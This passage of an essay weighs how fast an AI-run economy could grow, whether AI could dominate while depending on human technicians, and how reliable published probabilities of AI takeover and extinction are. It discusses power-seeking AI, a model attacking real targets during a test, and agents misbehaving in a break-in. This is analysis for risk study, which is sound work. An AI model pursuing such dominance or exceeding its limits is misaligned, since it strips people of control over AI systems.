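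A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of non-stop work. Robots could then build factories that made more robots. Today new factories need new workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce their own workers, far more output could go into expansion.

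Binder estimates the speed from official American tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Further data show how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates $g$, the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. Output then doubles every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

years. His more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts $g$ at 0.56 if factories use their equipment as they do now, and at 0.79 if it runs almost continuously. The doubling times are about 15 months and 10½ months. Earlier work by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar at Forethought, a research group, reached similar conclusions about a fully automated economy.

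The calculation assumes 2017 production methods, so better technology could speed up growth. But the first doubling would be slower, because today's economy makes few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, energy production takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years.

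Readers of Part 1 asked whether chip production would limit the rest of industry. Binder replied that chip-making needs only a small fraction of the total equipment, though he had not studied it in detail. Cost is a poor guide here, since a cheap part can stop a factory if nobody knows how to make it. The tables record a chip plant's purchases but omit its engineers' knowledge. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to mass-produce. An AI society that mainly wanted to survive might make do with those and think more slowly.

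Binder also argues that if one task in 20 could not be automated, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The argument holds for growth but doesn't show that AI could do without people, because an economy 20 times the size of today's would still halt if those workers stopped working. An industrial explosion could therefore happen while AI still depended on people. A small group of machines could also become self-sufficient with little growth.

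Binder's model also assumes that AI can already do all the necessary work. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a Forethought interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because we can't tell from the tables whether owners would want to reinvest so much or whether governments would let them.

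### How much the doubling time matters

Suppose the world has one million robots that can do any physical job. Matching the human workforce of about 3.5 billion would take a 3,500-fold increase, or about 11.8 doublings ($\log_2 3500$).

| Doubling time | Years to reach 3.5 billion robots | Robots added in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3.3 billion |
| 1 year | 12 | 1.75 billion |
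| 3 years | 35 | 720 million |
| 8 years, as for industrial robots now | 94 | 290 million |

If a robot weighs 70 kg and a motor vehicle 1.5 tonnes, the 1.75 billion robots added in a year would weigh slightly less than the roughly 90 million vehicles the world makes annually. A three-month doubling time is much harder to believe with present methods. Even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built exceptionally fast, took 168 days, and the power stations and mines would have to double as quickly as the robots.

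The robots' working speed matters less. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3–10 times slower than people. A robot five times slower but working 20 hours a day would do half as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. Matching the human workforce would then take twice as many robots as people, which is only one more doubling.

The starting date is much less certain. TechNode reports a projection that 60,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. If shipments grow steadily in between, the total would pass one million during 2030. But the example starts only when a million robots can do any physical job, and today's humanoids are a long way from that.

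### Why it could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as slowly as earlier technologies did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to keep improving, but think people will be slow to turn capable models into useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work.

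Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power and leaving everything else alone, which didn't work. The benefits came when they rearranged whole factories around the new technology, which took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

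He also reports that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it useless for running a power station unattended.

Many of the limits on AI are also outside the AI itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising, and a cleverer model would not change that by itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) repeated that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would. Lee is similarly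 cautious because robots and self-driving cars have taken longer than people expected. He thinks self-sufficiency could take 50 years or more, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. He compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, whom employers could put to work quickly. Narayanan doubts this because factory owners who bought electric power also hoped they could simply swap it in for their old power source. But electrification is better evidence about converting old factories than about building new ones. A company that designs a plant for robots has no existing layout or workforce to reorganise, though it still needs land, permits and a grid connection.

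Binder also doubts that regulation could stop the process, because countries with looser rules would pull ahead, as they do in Critch's story. This argument is more convincing for factories in general than for the whole supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could obstruct that part of the chain for a long time.

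Slow adoption of AI would give people more time, but it wouldn't mean that machines will always need them. A factory that takes 40 years to adapt could still end up with no human workers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, say they don't know what will follow the period they describe.

### If people kept working for the machines

AI systems could avoid most of these difficulties if people kept maintaining them. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, who already mine its materials cheaply and spend trillions of dollars on its progress. Pay, persuasion or habit might keep them at work. A technician could spend a career repairing the servers of an AI-run company without knowing that no person was in charge.

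Employing the people machines still needed might not cost the AI much. Suppose machines did everything except the work of one million technicians. Paying these technicians ten times the average wage would cost about 0.3% of what the world's 3.5 billion workers now earn. The AI would have to keep the technicians content but could ignore nearly everyone else, much as some dictators need only the loyalty of their army.

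An AI whose hardware would fail without human technicians could dominate society, but it would not be detached from people. Those technicians could have enormous leverage if they were hard to replace and willing to act together. But if they also relied on the AI for food and heating, its dominance could be very hard to reverse long before it could survive without people.

An AI that needed people would have a reason to look after them, as Butler hoped, but not to give them a say in how society was run. The protection would also weaken as robots improved, and the technicians might themselves install the robots that replaced them.

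## What probabilities have been given, and how far to trust them

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to well over half. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some comes from asking different people different questions. Nearly all the estimates are about people dying or losing power. Researchers have hardly ever asked how likely machines would be to then sustain a society of their own.

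### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest published survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave high probabilities.

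In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents also judged how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in all three years, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The 2023 answers are now more than three years old and predate today's AI agents.

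Newer surveys measure attitudes more than probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers and concluded that they are generally not worried about the existential threat (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). These findings don't necessarily conflict with a median of 5%. A researcher who gives that number might support a slowdown for other reasons, or might consider the risk too small or too distant to worry about.

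### Expert panels and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. They considered this chance both if progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and if it is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

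The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100.

The clearest comparison between experts and superforecasters on extinction comes from a 2022 tournament, which Grace and colleagues summarise. The 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The expert groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%.

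The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

| Group and date | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
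| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

### Individual estimates

Such numbers became a public controversy in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

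*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited remark gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

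The different deadlines make these figures hard to compare. One way round this is to convert each into a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds up the monthly rates to get a cumulative hazard $H$, which corresponds to a probability of

$$1 - e^{-H}.$$

If the risk were constant, a 70% chance in three years would mean a risk of about 3.3% a month, and a 10% chance in ten years would mean about 0.09% a month. The monthly risks differ nearly fortyfold, even though the stated probabilities differ only sevenfold. The risk would not be constant, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats part of the danger as coming from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. It also cites a worked example by the AI Futures Project, with a 75% chance of catastrophe over a period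 of full-speed progress.

Older estimates by well-known people are often vaguer about the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. Both estimates could include a war fought with obedient AI weapons.

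In his 2023 post "My views on 'doom'", Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one. On those numbers, most people would survive in about half of takeovers, and an estimate of extinction alone would leave those cases out.

### What the questions leave out

None of these questions closely matches the three tests for a lasting AI civilisation. Under the 2026 panel's question, a plague that terrorists designed with AI would count, even if people stayed in charge afterwards, but a takeover in which nobody died would not. The adversarial collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's economy or population tiny for at least a million years, so a rich, AI-run economy with several billion powerless people would not have counted.

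The researcher survey comes closer because it includes disempowerment. But respondents had to decide for themselves whether a comfortable life without influence was "severe" disempowerment, and whether permanent rule by a human dictator counted. Grace and colleagues also asked about AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing people's role in decisions. More than 30% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern. That figure measures concern rather than probability, because people can be very concerned about something unlikely if it would be bad enough.

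Converting an estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment into an estimate of a lasting AI civilisation takes further assumptions. Suppose someone gives extinction or severe disempowerment a 5% chance, thinks AI systems would be in charge in 60% of those cases, and thinks the machines would last in 70% of those. The chance of a lasting AI civilisation from these cases is then about 2%. But the person might add 3 percentage points for futures in which AI systems were in charge but people lived too comfortably to count as severely disempowered. Depending on the assumptions, the final figure could be lower or higher than the original one.

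### Carlsmith's six steps

Few people show how they arrived at their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
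| People can affordably build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
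| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Carlsmith first published the 5% figure in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He must have changed more than his view of how soon people could build such AI, because even if the first two steps were certain, his original probabilities for the other four multiply to just under 10%.

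Events since then have mostly affected those first two steps. Agents now do long software tasks, and companies compete to sell them. Raising both probabilities to 95% gives a total of about 9%. The evidence on the third step is mixed. Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test, but newer models behaved better in a simulation of the incident. No AI incident has come close to the fourth step's $1 trillion of damage. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can take a week to notice its agents misbehaving, but it is little evidence of whether people could lose control permanently.

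The last step is partly a moral judgement, so someone who welcomes AI successors could accept the first five steps and reject the sixth. A final step about whether the machines could keep running without people would be more useful for estimating the chance of a lasting AI civilisation.

The combined probability is sensitive to small changes in the individual estimates. It would be 1.6% if every estimate were ten percentage points lower, and nearly 13% if each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%. A reader could find both sets of estimates reasonable, although the resulting risks differ by a factor of about eight.

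Splitting a forecast into many steps can also make it too low. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, and almost any event looks unlikely when split into enough steps. People also tend to estimate each step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage while seeking power, that would be strong evidence that ordinary safeguards had failed, so the next step should look much more likely than it does today.

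### Several routes to the same outcome

Carlsmith's calculation covers only one route, in which AI systems seek power because of faults in their goals. AI might also come to dominate society through automated firms, legal rights or a deliberate handover. If there were three routes with a 5% chance each, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

The routes probably share causes, which would lower the chance that at least one happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments fail to control competition between AI companies, and that each route has a 25% chance if they fail and no chance if they succeed. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to under 12%. If all three always happened together, it would be 5%.

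This method can exaggerate the probability as easily as the other can understate it. Ten independent routes at 5% each would give about 40%, so a writer could get an alarming number by splitting one scenario into ten versions and treating them as independent. Automated firms and gradual disempowerment overlap so much that they probably shouldn't be counted as separate risks.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability, but they set out what a more careful calculation would need. They want a separate argument for each step, because evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. For a route that runs through a disaster, the steps are that the first failure has serious effects, these spread, people fail to stop them, and recovery fails too. Peaceful disempowerment would need its own arguments, starting with the first transfer of decisions to AI and ending with the loss of any way back.

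They also advise looking for weaknesses that several routes share. For example, if the same AI model wrote a government's rules and monitored other AI systems for signs of takeover, one hidden fault could make two routes more likely.

An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of six successive steps leaves out disasters that begin with several steps at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps sudden and gradual loss of control separately, and notes that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw.

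### How much wording and sampling matter

Grace and colleagues asked different groups three versions of the extinction question. When they asked about AI in general, 47% of respondents gave a chance above 10%. When they asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, 51% did. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine, though the difference is small and the two questions went to different people.

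The effect on dates was much larger. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every job until 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich thinks the survey's framing favours answers about existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

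The estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on AI catastrophe, the audience answered an adapted version of the main question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the organisers had also added a condition that AI development went "unimpeded", so the difference doesn't come only from the audience.

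Even professional forecasters can make mistakes with wording. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's early questions asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario of AI progress, but its report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities that each scenario would happen. The institute corrected this after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

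*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep such numbers consistent. Its 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, and either $100 billion of losses or a million deaths could count as a catastrophe, so the estimates imply something much milder. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

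Asking more respondents doesn't necessarily add evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the main survey question. Their answer of about 10% probably reflects what people have written on the subject more than the risk itself.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have proved that they can predict many kinds of events. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting. People who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying its risks, so specialists' high estimates may partly reflect who chose to specialise.

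But this can't easily explain the whole gap. In the 2022 tournament, experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median probability of 2% to extinction caused by AI, five times the superforecasters' figure, though their careers did not depend on AI being dangerous. Superforecasters also earned their reputations mainly on questions that resolved within a few years. Forecasting from how often something has happened before works well for elections and wars, but the first machines that can outthink people have no obvious precedent.

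Part of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration were much closer on the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that AI could do terrible harm eventually but that this century was too soon.

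### The record on speed and the record on control

Recent events have gone against forecasters who expected slow progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". He found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the total had reached $100 billion by July.

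Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Both experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

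Faster AI progress should raise most people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but by a limited amount. Using the median expert's figures from 2026, someone who thought rapid progress 20% likely and slow progress 80% likely would put the risk of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3.6%. If recent surprises made that person 80% confident of rapid progress, the estimate would rise to 8.4%. Certainty would raise it only to 10%. An estimate above 10% would require a different view of what very capable AI would do.

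A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress, such as that of *AI 2027*, is weak evidence that a forecast about whether humans will keep control of AI is right. Similarly, someone who wrongly expected slow progress might still be right that companies will notice dangerous behaviour and correct it.

AI has never surpassed people, so nobody has a record of predicting who controls a civilisation afterwards. Checking whether a forecaster's 3% predictions are accurate would require many of them. If they were accurate, about three in 100 independent events should happen, though there would still be a 5% chance that none did. With a single event, forecasts of 3% and 0.4% look almost equally good if nothing happens, and nobody will be left to score them if humanity dies out.

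Reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against the concerned group's view. Suppose someone thinks the concerned and sceptical groups are equally likely to be right, and that half of the concerned group's 20% risk falls before 2050. If no catastrophe happens by then, their confidence in the concerned group should fall only from 50% to 47%.

Questions about intermediate steps could be settled much sooner. The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the two groups, about 20 percentage points, by only one point.
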